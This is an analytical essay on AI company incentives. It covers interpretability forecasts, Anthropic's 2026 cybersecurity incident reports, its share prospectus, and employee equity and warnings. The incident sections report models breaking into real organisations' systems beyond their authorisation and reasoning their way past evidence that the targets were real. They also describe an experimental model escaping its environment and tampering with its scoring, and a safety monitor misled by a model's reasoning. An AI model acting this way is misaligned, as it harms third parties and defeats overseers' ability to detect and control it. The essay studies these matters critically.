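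Amodei's forecast is much less aggressive than his 2027 goal. He would "bet strongly" on a reliable diagnostic for very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), so his forecast could still be right if Anthropic misses the goal. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He therefore seems to have based the goal on when people would need the tool rather than when he expected to have it.

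It will be hard to judge whether the goal has been met, because measuring what fraction of a model's problems a method detects requires knowing how many problems the model has. Researchers can count problems they have planted, as in Anthropic's exercise, but these may be easier to find than problems that arise on their own. Amodei also did not say how large a fraction would count as "most", or how often a method must work to count as reliable.

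### Who would profit from interpretability

Amodei held shares in Anthropic as a co-founder, and the company had raised $3.5 billion in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. He disclosed at least part of this commercial interest, writing that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage" in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. One example is mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations that today's models cannot give. He told competitors who disliked this prospect to invest in interpretability too.

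His requests to governments also suited the company. He wanted a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety practices, but not one requiring them to scan their models, because he thought the science was too immature to know what such a law should require. He also supported controls on exporting chips to China, partly to buy time for interpretability. These positions are defensible, and he had long supported the chip controls. But his case is strongest if interpretability is close enough to be worth buying time for but too far off for the law to require, and Anthropic would benefit if legislators believed both.

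Anthropic was also "investing in interpretability startups", which Amodei did not name. One was Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting and adjusting the inner workings of AI models. A week before the essay, Goodfire had announced a $50 million funding round led by Menlo Ventures, already a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic also took part. Amodei thanked Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, for comments on a draft, without mentioning that McGrath worked at Goodfire. Anthropic's holding in Goodfire was too small to have mattered much to Amodei. Goodfire's other investors had more to gain from the essay, since they would profit if customers believed both that opaque models are dangerous and that tools for examining them will soon work.

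### Nanda's reply

Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who had called Andreessen Horowitz's claim false, criticised a common argument for interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post written in a personal capacity. The argument is that a deceptive AI can easily control what it says but would struggle to fake its internal activity, so people must look inside it to know whether it is deceptive. Nanda used to believe this. He now thinks that people who make this argument judge tests of behaviour more strictly than they judge interpretability.

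Even the best interpretability tools describe a model's activity with some error, so a search that finds no deception might have missed it. Nanda preferred to combine several imperfect methods. Researchers could read a model's chain of thought, ask many copies of the model the same question and check for inconsistencies, or set traps that might expose a deceptive model. Interpretability would be another source of evidence, but he did not think it would necessarily be the best one.

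Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the title suggests. Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he was thinking mainly of superintelligence. A method that found 90% of a model's problems would meet Amodei's goal but fall far short of that standard. Nanda originally set out to refute the claim that interpretability was the *only* reliable way to detect deception, but he later added a correction saying that, on a closer reading, Amodei hadn't quite made that claim. One of the field's leading researchers missed a qualifier in Amodei's essay, so journalists and legislators surely can too.

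Nanda works for a competitor of Anthropic, but he has built his career on interpretability, and pessimism about it doesn't obviously help him. He was also not very confident in his view. He called forecasting research "a highly questionable endeavour" and said he could not reason well about what thousands of AI researchers might discover. OpenAI had been counting on such discoveries in 2023.

His own team acted on his view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and seven colleagues reported that over the past year they had turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to problems where they could measure whether they were helping. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead".

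### Interpretability in late 2026

The best results since Amodei's essay concern models that recognise when they are being tested and so might behave well only then. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's study of this problem in Claude 4.5 Sonnet as an influence.

Anthropic has since developed a tool that translates a model's internal activity into readable sentences, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from May and June 2026. Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested without saying so in its output. The digest also describes Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a method that picks out a small set of concepts a model uses for reasoning in several steps, including some that it never writes down.

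These findings are good evidence that interpretability can detect an important problem that other methods miss. They do not show that it can detect most problems, because researchers made these findings one at a time and had some idea of what they were looking for.

Lindsey's update, published on 3 December 2026, describes a change at Anthropic much like the one at Google DeepMind. The interpretability team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has moved towards work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes reading the chain of thought less useful and studying the model's internals more urgent.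 Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in the real world, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

Amodei asked for detection, not complete understanding, so the team's new priorities could well serve his goal better than its old ones. Still, if interpretability already detected most problems reliably, the team would have less need to work out after the fact why a model had misbehaved. With only a few weeks left, Anthropic is very unlikely to meet the goal by New Year's Day, though it could conceivably meet a looser version by the end of 2027.

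Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", because efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This matters more for OpenAI's old goal than for Amodei's, since a method of aligning superintelligence would have to work in situations that nobody had trained for. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, however, describes a result in which training a model on the reasons for good behaviour, in varied settings, carried over to new situations. Lindsey's admission can't have helped Anthropic sell Claude, but it helps justify his own team's budget, because it gives the company a reason to study why training fails.

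### Would a missed date show bias?

Ambitious projects often run late, even when they have no investors. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy and have found it even in students predicting when they will finish their theses. If unbiased research teams miss 80% of their ambitious goals and biased ones miss 95%, then by the rule for revising beliefs set out earlier, a single miss multiplies the odds that a team is biased by only about 1.2.

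A better test would ask company researchers and independent ones to forecast the same well-defined result. Let *C* be the date the company gives, *I* the date the independent researchers give, and *A* the date when the result actually arrives. The company's extra lateness is:

$$(A - C) - (A - I) = I - C$$

Suppose the company predicts a result by 2027, independent forecasters predict 2030, and it arrives in 2032. The company's forecast was five years too early and the independent forecast was two years too early, so two years of the company's error are shared and three are specific to the company. Those three years are the gap between the two forecasts, which doesn't depend on when the result arrives, so researchers could measure it now.

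If company researchers predict earlier dates than other researchers do, their equity may not be the reason. They may know about unpublished results that justify an earlier date, in which case their forecasts should turn out to be more accurate. Optimists may also be more likely to join AI companies, and would be optimistic without any shares. Comparing colleagues who have similar knowledge but different amounts of equity would help test these explanations, as would tracking the same people's forecasts as they join and leave companies.

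No matched set of forecasts seems to exist for either goal. The closest is a late 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. Only about a fifth of respondents thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. That sounds more pessimistic than Amodei, but knowing the true reasons for a choice is harder than detecting most problems, and the survey predates the results that encouraged him. Some respondents also worked in the industry. Critics of interpretability have mostly argued about whether it is useful, not about when it will work. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, for example, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it, a claim that can't be checked against a target date.

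The compute pledge is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than either target date is of bias. Nobody knew in 2023 how long it would take to align a superintelligence, but OpenAI knew how many chips it had and decided every quarter who could use them. The planning fallacy therefore can't explain why its managers kept refusing the team's requests for compute.

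## Anthropic's 2026 incident reports and share prospectus

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic had to explain why several of its models had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. At first it mainly blamed a badly configured test. By 9 September it had concluded that the models themselves were misaligned, and seven weeks later it filed to sell shares to the public.

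Anthropic was already heading for that sale before any of the incidents came out. In June Semafor described it as a start-up "on the precipice of a $1 trillion IPO" (a company's first sale of shares to the public). Everyone who held Anthropic shares therefore had a reason to prefer a mild account in both July and September. Because that financial interest stayed roughly constant, it can't by itself explain why the account changed.

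### The July report

The first account was Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. Anthropic measures how well its models can attack computer systems by having them break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside firm, Irregular, had built these tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. Models reached the internet in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, and across those six runs they broke into the systems of three organisations. The models ran without the misuse filters that Anthropic puts on its products because the tests were meant to measure their full abilities.

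Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software set up around a model. It argued that the models believed the real systems they attacked were part of the exercise, based on chains of thought in which the models repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated.

Anthropic's account was fairly candid. The company admitted that Claude Opus 4.7 had kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, and that the lengths to which Claude Mythos 5 had gone fell short of "ideal behavior". It also conceded that there was no sharp line between an operational failure and an alignment failure. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, which might never have become known if Anthropic had not publicised them.

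Nine days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic ended its report with four differences between the two cases, all in its own favour. One was that it had found the incidents in a "proactive review", although it had started that review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and in response to it. Another was that its newest model had stopped after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic later reran that model from several points in the same transcript, the model usually went on attacking, so the stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

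This is partly due to haste. Anthropic published one week after opening the review, and reading transcripts is the quickest way to form a view of what a model was doing.

### The letter to Congress

On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and other members of Congress sent Anthropic a long list of questions. One asked whether the company had tested its models' beliefs in any way other than reading what the models had written about them. Anthropic had based its classification on those writings, although its own earlier research had found that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what drives its behaviour.

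Anthropic answered on 24 August, and Casar's office published the answer on 2 September with its press release *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). In a letter to Amodei the same day, Casar (2026) called the answer insufficient. He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs, had not fully answered whether these three incidents were the only ones, and had described follow-up experiments but said very little about their results. He also quoted Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 had recognised that its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and had "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

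According to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who scrutinises AI companies, Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that they should not be read as "evidence of misaligned goals". This statement caused the most trouble, but it is available only second-hand, in a list of Calvin's complaints that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

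Calvin gives no date for the letter. It was probably the 24 August letter. However, Casar's reply does not quote the sentence, and he had set a second deadline of 15 September, so Anthropic may have written again. The date matters because in August the company could say that its analysis was unfinished, but in mid-September the sentence would have contradicted an assessment it had published days before.

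The sentence may be true if read very literally. Anthropic has never reported that a model in these incidents pursued a goal of its own, and the September assessment again found no goals beyond the assigned task. But a legislator would naturally take the sentence to mean that the model had stayed aligned and the only failure was a network connection left open by mistake. A model that keeps attacking a company it has identified as real is not doing what its developers intend, however one describes its goals.

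According to Calvin, Anthropic later backed away from the statement. Ethan Perez, one of its researchers, reportedly called it a mistake that did not reflect the company's best understanding. Anthropic does not seem to have published a formal correction addressed to Congress, so on this point it may have done little better than Andreessen Horowitz. Unlike that firm, however, it explained its revised view at length on its own website.

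Amodei answered Calvin in October. He took responsibility for the letter and two other episodes, according to Mowshowitz's summary, and agreed that they "could have been handled better", while suggesting that the right number of such errors is not zero. Amodei himself said that "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic". He argued that the company's costly decisions in favour of safety far outweighed Calvin's list, citing examples such as its support for California's AI safety law and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz accepted that these decisions had been expensive but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. The exchange does not establish who wrote the sentence, or whether anyone who had seen the experiments approved it.

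### From operational failure to misalignment

On 31 August, one week after the reply to Casar, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a different account. It attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security "as well as two alignment issues". These were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it continue, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

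Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks were partly responsible, since a model that can score well only by cheating may learn to cheat elsewhere. In April it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, and it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems. To test this connection, its researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that were open to cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The company's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

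The experiment is good evidence that bad training tasks can produce such behaviour. Anthropic also drew a more convenient conclusion, that its own quality control "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents" like those other companies had reported. That could be true, but outsiders would need to know what those companies' training tasks were like to judge it.

The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026. In it, Anthropic retracts its July reading, writing that "In retrospect, we should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs based on what the models had written.

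The retraction was based on several experiments. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also showed fresh copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, without the preceding history, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it said. Together, these results make it hard to believe that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake.

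Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as permitted. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its July search had missed. It found the transcripts in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

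The assessment describes a choice between two versions of Mythos 5 that bears directly on commercial interest. Anthropic trained one version with tasks that taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked its way, and the other without them. There was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic expected customers to agree and released that version. It now calls removing the tasks a mistake and says this probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

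In this case, market pressure affected the product months before anyone had to write a public statement about it. Anthropic admitted this a few weeks before a share sale, which comes close to a statement against interest. The admission was perhaps less against its interest than it looks, because Anthropic had by then agreed to let outsiders read the transcripts and question its staff, and someone else might have disclosed the problem first.

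### What METR has reviewed

The outside evaluator is METR, an organisation that assesses the dangers of advanced AI models. By 9 September it had signed an agreement to investigate the incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December. Eight weeks from the announcement would have been around 4 November, and Anthropic went public on 19 November, so the first buyers of its shares had only the company's own analysis of the incidents.

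METR has published other reviews of Anthropic that are easy to mistake for this one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a company report from August using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

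Two more reviews, both from 5 November, deal with how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers go faster. That is a reasonable safety concern, but a company with trade secrets would also want such redactions two weeks before selling shares. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that they are trusting its judgment on much of the evidence.

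### The prospectus

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales. The filing contains a preliminary prospectus, where investors are supposed to learn what they are buying.

| Date (2026) | Statement | Main audience | Account given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Incident report by Anthropic | The public and other AI companies | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure |
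| Probably 24 August | Anthropic's letter, as quoted by Calvin | Congress | A consequence of the misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals |
| 31 August | Post on alignment and security by Anthropic | The public and testing partners | An operational failure and two alignment issues |
| 9 September | Alignment assessment by Anthropic | Researchers | Two forms of misalignment, which a misconfigured test exposed |
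| 20 October | Review by Jurkovic and colleagues | The public | Covers the August Risk Report, not the incidents |
| 26 October | Prospectus from Anthropic | Investors | Warnings about the dangers of AI in general, up to existential risk |
| 5 November | Two reviews by METR | The public | Cover AI-assisted research, not the incidents |

Anthropic gave legislators the mildest account and researchers the harshest. Timing explains part of the difference, since the harshest account also came after the most work. It explains less of the gap between the letter and the 31 August post, if the letter does date from 24 August. Anthropic was already running experiments on the models' beliefs when it answered Casar, and it is very unlikely to have discovered both alignment issues in the following week. Perhaps the people who deal with Congress had not talked to the people running the experiments.

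Anthropic tells investors that AI may pose an existential risk, that its ability to measure alignment is declining, and that its models carry out some of its safety research. The September assessment illustrates how the last two problems could combine. One of the company's monitors, itself built on a Claude model, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation misled it. When researchers removed that reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

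Another warning is that Anthropic's revenue depends partly on customers seeing it as a company focused on safety. This gives the company a conflict of interest in its own accounts, including every statement in the table. If customers pay for a reputation for safety, news of an incident threatens sales, but a frank investigation of the incident may protect those sales. Anthropic's candour in September therefore cost it less than the same candour would cost a firm that competed only on price.

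### Why a prospectus reads differently from an essay

Amodei ran little legal risk when he wrote in 2025 that he hoped interpretability would detect most model problems by 2027. An investor who sues over an essay usually has to rely on the SEC's general rule against fraud, which requires proof that the author lied or was reckless.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted one needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove that the company knew. Directors and the banks that run the sale can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Someone who paid $100 in the offering and sold at $70 could claim up to $30, less any part of the fall that the company proves was not caused by the misstatement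 or omission. In a very large offering, this potential liability gives the company a strong reason to have lawyers review every sentence of the statement.

Forecasts in an initial public offering also get less legal protection than usual. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that shields many companies from private investors' lawsuits over forecasts accompanied by meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. Courts may still reject a claim over a forecast if specific warnings accompany it. The company's lawyers have a strong reason to cut predictions and add warnings, because an extra warning costs almost nothing and omitting a risk that comes true can cost billions.

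Companies have reasons not to pile warnings into a prospectus. SEC rules call for the material risks of the particular investment and discourage generic ones, and the company still has to persuade people to buy. Courts have also held that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already happened. After 9 September, Anthropic would have risked misleading investors if it had written that its models might one day take harmful actions without disclosing that some already had.

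### What the filing shows about belief

The warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic's executives fear what they are building, because lawyers would want them included whether or not the executives were afraid. Suppose 95% of AI companies whose leaders believed in existential risk would mention it in a prospectus, and 80% of those whose leaders did not. Seeing the warning would then multiply the odds of sincere belief by only about 1.2. The real percentages are unknown, but prospectuses from other AI companies would help in estimating them. If competitors with similar technology and lawyers left the warning out, its presence in Anthropic's filing would be stronger evidence of sincere belief.

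Readers can learn more from a reassuring statement in a prospectus. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can be grounds for a claim if the speaker does not sincerely hold it, or if omitting facts about its basis makes it misleading. A company would take a serious risk if it wrote "we believe our safeguards are adequate" after its own safety staff had told it otherwise. But executives, bankers and lawyers write a prospectus together, so the statement may not reflect a single shared belief.

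Warnings given outside the filing are somewhat better evidence, because no securities law required them and some drew criticism. Three weeks before the filing, Stan (2026) reported in *'Panic-inducing'* that Senator Bernie Moreno had accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach". Such warnings can also benefit the companies that give them. In a September Associated Press article, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, Burke asked what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings and noted that both were trying to shape how AI is controlled.

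Anthropic tested what Mythos 5 believed by rerunning it with the evidence changed. No similar test can show whether the upcoming share sale influenced what Anthropic said publicly in the summer of 2026. The closest substitute would be to examine drafts of the July report, the letter and the prospectus, along with records of what the safety researchers were telling executives in the same weeks. Shareholders who sued under section 11 might be able to obtain some of these documents.

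Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger, while some of the press treated its warnings as extraordinary. Before the filing, State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) pointed out how odd it was for a company to have to explain that risk to the SEC.

The two sides judge the prospectus by different standards. An ordinary prospectus lists risks such as competitors and exchange rates, so any mention of existential risk is startling by comparison. Mowshowitz writes for people who already take that risk seriously, and he would compare the filing with what Anthropic's own researchers say. By that standard he has a good case. Seven weeks earlier, the researchers had written that their models attacked real systems for hours under biased reasoning, that testing before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that making extremely powerful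 models robustly aligned was "an unsolved technical challenge". The cover of the prospectus presents safety as one of the company's commitments and refers readers to page 26 for the risks.

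## Lab employees' shares and what they say in public

Much of what the public knows about safety inside AI companies comes from posts and interviews by current and former employees, rather than from documents vetted by lawyers, such as a prospectus. AI companies pay many of these people partly in shares. The shares vest over time, meaning that employees gradually earn the right to keep them after leaving, and anyone who quits early loses the unvested shares. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell, because holders can usually do so only when the company arranges a sale.

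Shares can change what the public hears without anyone lying. Employees who own shares may come to believe what benefits them financially. People who think their company is dangerous may leave, so those who stay for years tend to be more hopeful. A company can also make people's shares depend on what they say about it, as OpenAI did until May 2024.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the week that the leaders of OpenAI's four-year alignment project resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. She wrote that anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2024). Signatories could not acknowledge that the agreement existed.

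*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that appeared soon afterwards, quotes a clause that made signatories liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach. Those damages could easily exceed everything a researcher owned. Vested shares are pay that people have already earned, so OpenAI was threatening to take back wages rather than offering anything new in exchange for silence.

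Kokotajlo refused to sign. He estimated that the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The post also lists Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger as free of the agreement, either because they had refused it or because OpenAI had never offered it to them.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the threat, writing "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Days later, Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that leaked documents suggested he did know, because he and other executives had signed papers containing it. His signature is weaker evidence of what he knew than that report suggests, since people sign things they haven't read, as Carmack seems to have done with the letter to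 Biden.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also released most of them from the ban on criticism, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reports that OpenAI promised to drop the ban from its standard paperwork but kept it for former staff whom the company had also promised not to criticize. Employees' ordinary duties of confidentiality remained. The message did not mention the occasional share sales that OpenAI arranged, and the company could still exclude people from them.

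### What the public could not hear

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people may have signed non-disparagement agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. Several people on its list said they had never signed, so 500 is a rough guess. Others on the list had gone on to work on testing or regulating AI, including at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes.

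Nobody can list the criticisms people withheld, but the agreement should have changed how listeners interpreted silence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a former employee knows of a serious safety failing, and that someone free to speak would report such a failing half the time. If the former employee is free to speak and says nothing, the listener's estimate should fall to about 18%. If the agreement cuts the chance of a report to 5%, silence should lower the estimate only to about 29%. Before May 2024, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew to make this correction, because the agreement was secret.

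One former employee wrote in a comment on the post that OpenAI had released him from the ban on criticism but not from the duty to keep the ban secret, so he had to ask for permission before he could say that he was free to criticize the company.

The threat to equity may still have mattered less than the scandal suggests. Beth Barnes of METR, who had signed the agreement, wrote in the same discussion that fear of a financial penalty never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the agreement didn't cover reasonable criticism. She thought researchers kept quiet more because of confidentiality agreements, a wish to be seen as neutral experts, and the risk that a company would stop collaborating with them or make life harder for their colleagues. People are poor judges of what influences them, but Barnes had at least dealt with her own conflict by selling her OpenAI shares in 2023.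 She had tried to donate them earlier, but OpenAI did not allow it.

Events after OpenAI withdrew the threat fit her account. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies published a letter calling for protections for staff who raise concerns, and he told the press that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build human-level AI first. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Kokotajlo had kept his freedom to criticise OpenAI but was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. These could explain why he gave so few details, though he may also have had few to give.

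### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 in a post on X. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

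In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said. His timing is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, because if he had only been tired of the job, he could have stayed until November, when Anthropic went public, and left with shares.

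Forlini points out that Coxon can't be accused of urging caution while waiting to get rich from Anthropic's share sale. He still holds equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and could in principle gain if his post drove customers there from Anthropic. But he was harsher about OpenAI, whose staff, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", so raising the value of his remaining shares seems an unlikely motive.

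Critics complained that Coxon offered no proof. Forlini quotes the journalist Ian Krietzberg, who pointed out that Coxon had revealed no non-public information about either company. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. This made his account less dramatic but more believable. Speakers can show that they are sincere by giving up shares, but they still need evidence for their claims.

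Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day in a post that Newport reproduces in full in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. It begins by saying that Coxon is correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that the company still had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

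Hubinger's and Marks's shareholdings do not appear to be public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was planning to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. At that price, even one hundred-thousandth of the company would be worth $20 million.

Hubinger's statement that the company has no plan deserves more weight than his statement that it is trying its best. An employee with shares has an obvious reason to say that the company is trying its best. It is much harder to see how he would profit from saying that it has no plan, although alarm could help him argue for a bigger budget for his own team. He had also been consistent in what he told colleagues and the public. He had adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* from a document he wrote for colleagues, who would have noticed if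 he had been exaggerating for the public.

Employees' reasons for continuing to build AI need more scrutiny than their warnings. Marks wrote that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone. That may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for employees who own shares, because it lets them take the danger seriously while keeping their jobs and shares.

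### What a shareholder's warning is worth

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that went so strongly against the speaker's financial interest that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Courts consider the speaker's interest at the time of the statement. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's later decision to let people keep their equity doesn't weaken Kokotajlo's refusal to sign its non-disparagement agreement as evidence of his sincerity, because he expected to lose his equity when he refused.

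The formula for revising beliefs given earlier shows how much such a statement can be worth. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has no adequate way to control the AI it is building. Most shareholders would keep quiet about this even if it were true, so say they would give a warning 30% of the time if it were true and 3% of the time if it were false. After a warning, the listener's belief should be:

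$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.30}{0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.7 \times 0.03} = \frac{0.09}{0.111} \approx 81\%$$

Now suppose warnings also help sell the product, so shareholders would give a warning 20% of the time even if it were false. The same warning then raises the listener's belief only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.14), or about 39%. The listener should still give it some weight, but far less than before.

Repeating the 81% calculation for each new employee who speaks up would be a mistake. Three independent warnings of that strength would raise belief from 30% to 99.8%, but Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon, and all three had worked at the same company and seen much of the same evidence. Insiders are also better placed to know that a company lacks a plan than to know the chance of human extinction, which requires forecasting events that have never happened.

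### Are the warnings sales talk?

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions of the theory that AI companies profit from alarm. In one, a product smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to run a customer's business. In another, talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism. In the most popular version, frightened governments will trust only a few large companies with the technology and ban everyone else. This resembles Horowitz's complaint about Biden's order.

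Some of the language does sound like advertising, such as the line "Do not underestimate the power of this technology" from Coxon's post, quoted in Fortune (2026). But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan would not attract customers, because businesses want software they can control. The advertising theory therefore explains claims about how powerful AI is much better than it explains admissions that nobody can align it.

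Newport, a computer scientist, concluded that the companies were acting against their commercial interest out of ideology, even though he thinks the fear of superintelligence is misplaced and had good reason to call the posts hype. He also concluded that the companies could abandon their riskiest AI agents with almost no effect on projected revenue, and he welcomed a call to boycott their consumer products. One angry reader's reaction is little evidence about sales, but it is not a reaction that companies would want from marketing.

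The regulatory version is harder to dismiss, since large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff that small ones can't. A commenter on Newport's post objected that training a leading model already costs so much that regulation would add little to the barrier to entry. A company that supports requiring every developer to have a licence may be trying to shut out start-ups, but one that supports strict rules for only the largest developers is mostly asking for limits on itself and its closest competitors.

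Alexander calls all these stories clearly false. He and Kokotajlo co-wrote a 2025 forecast of how AI could go catastrophically wrong, so he is not neutral, but readers can check his arguments.

He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10% or more. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the field's most prestigious award with LeCun and have both warned of catastrophe. LeCun, who is not worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

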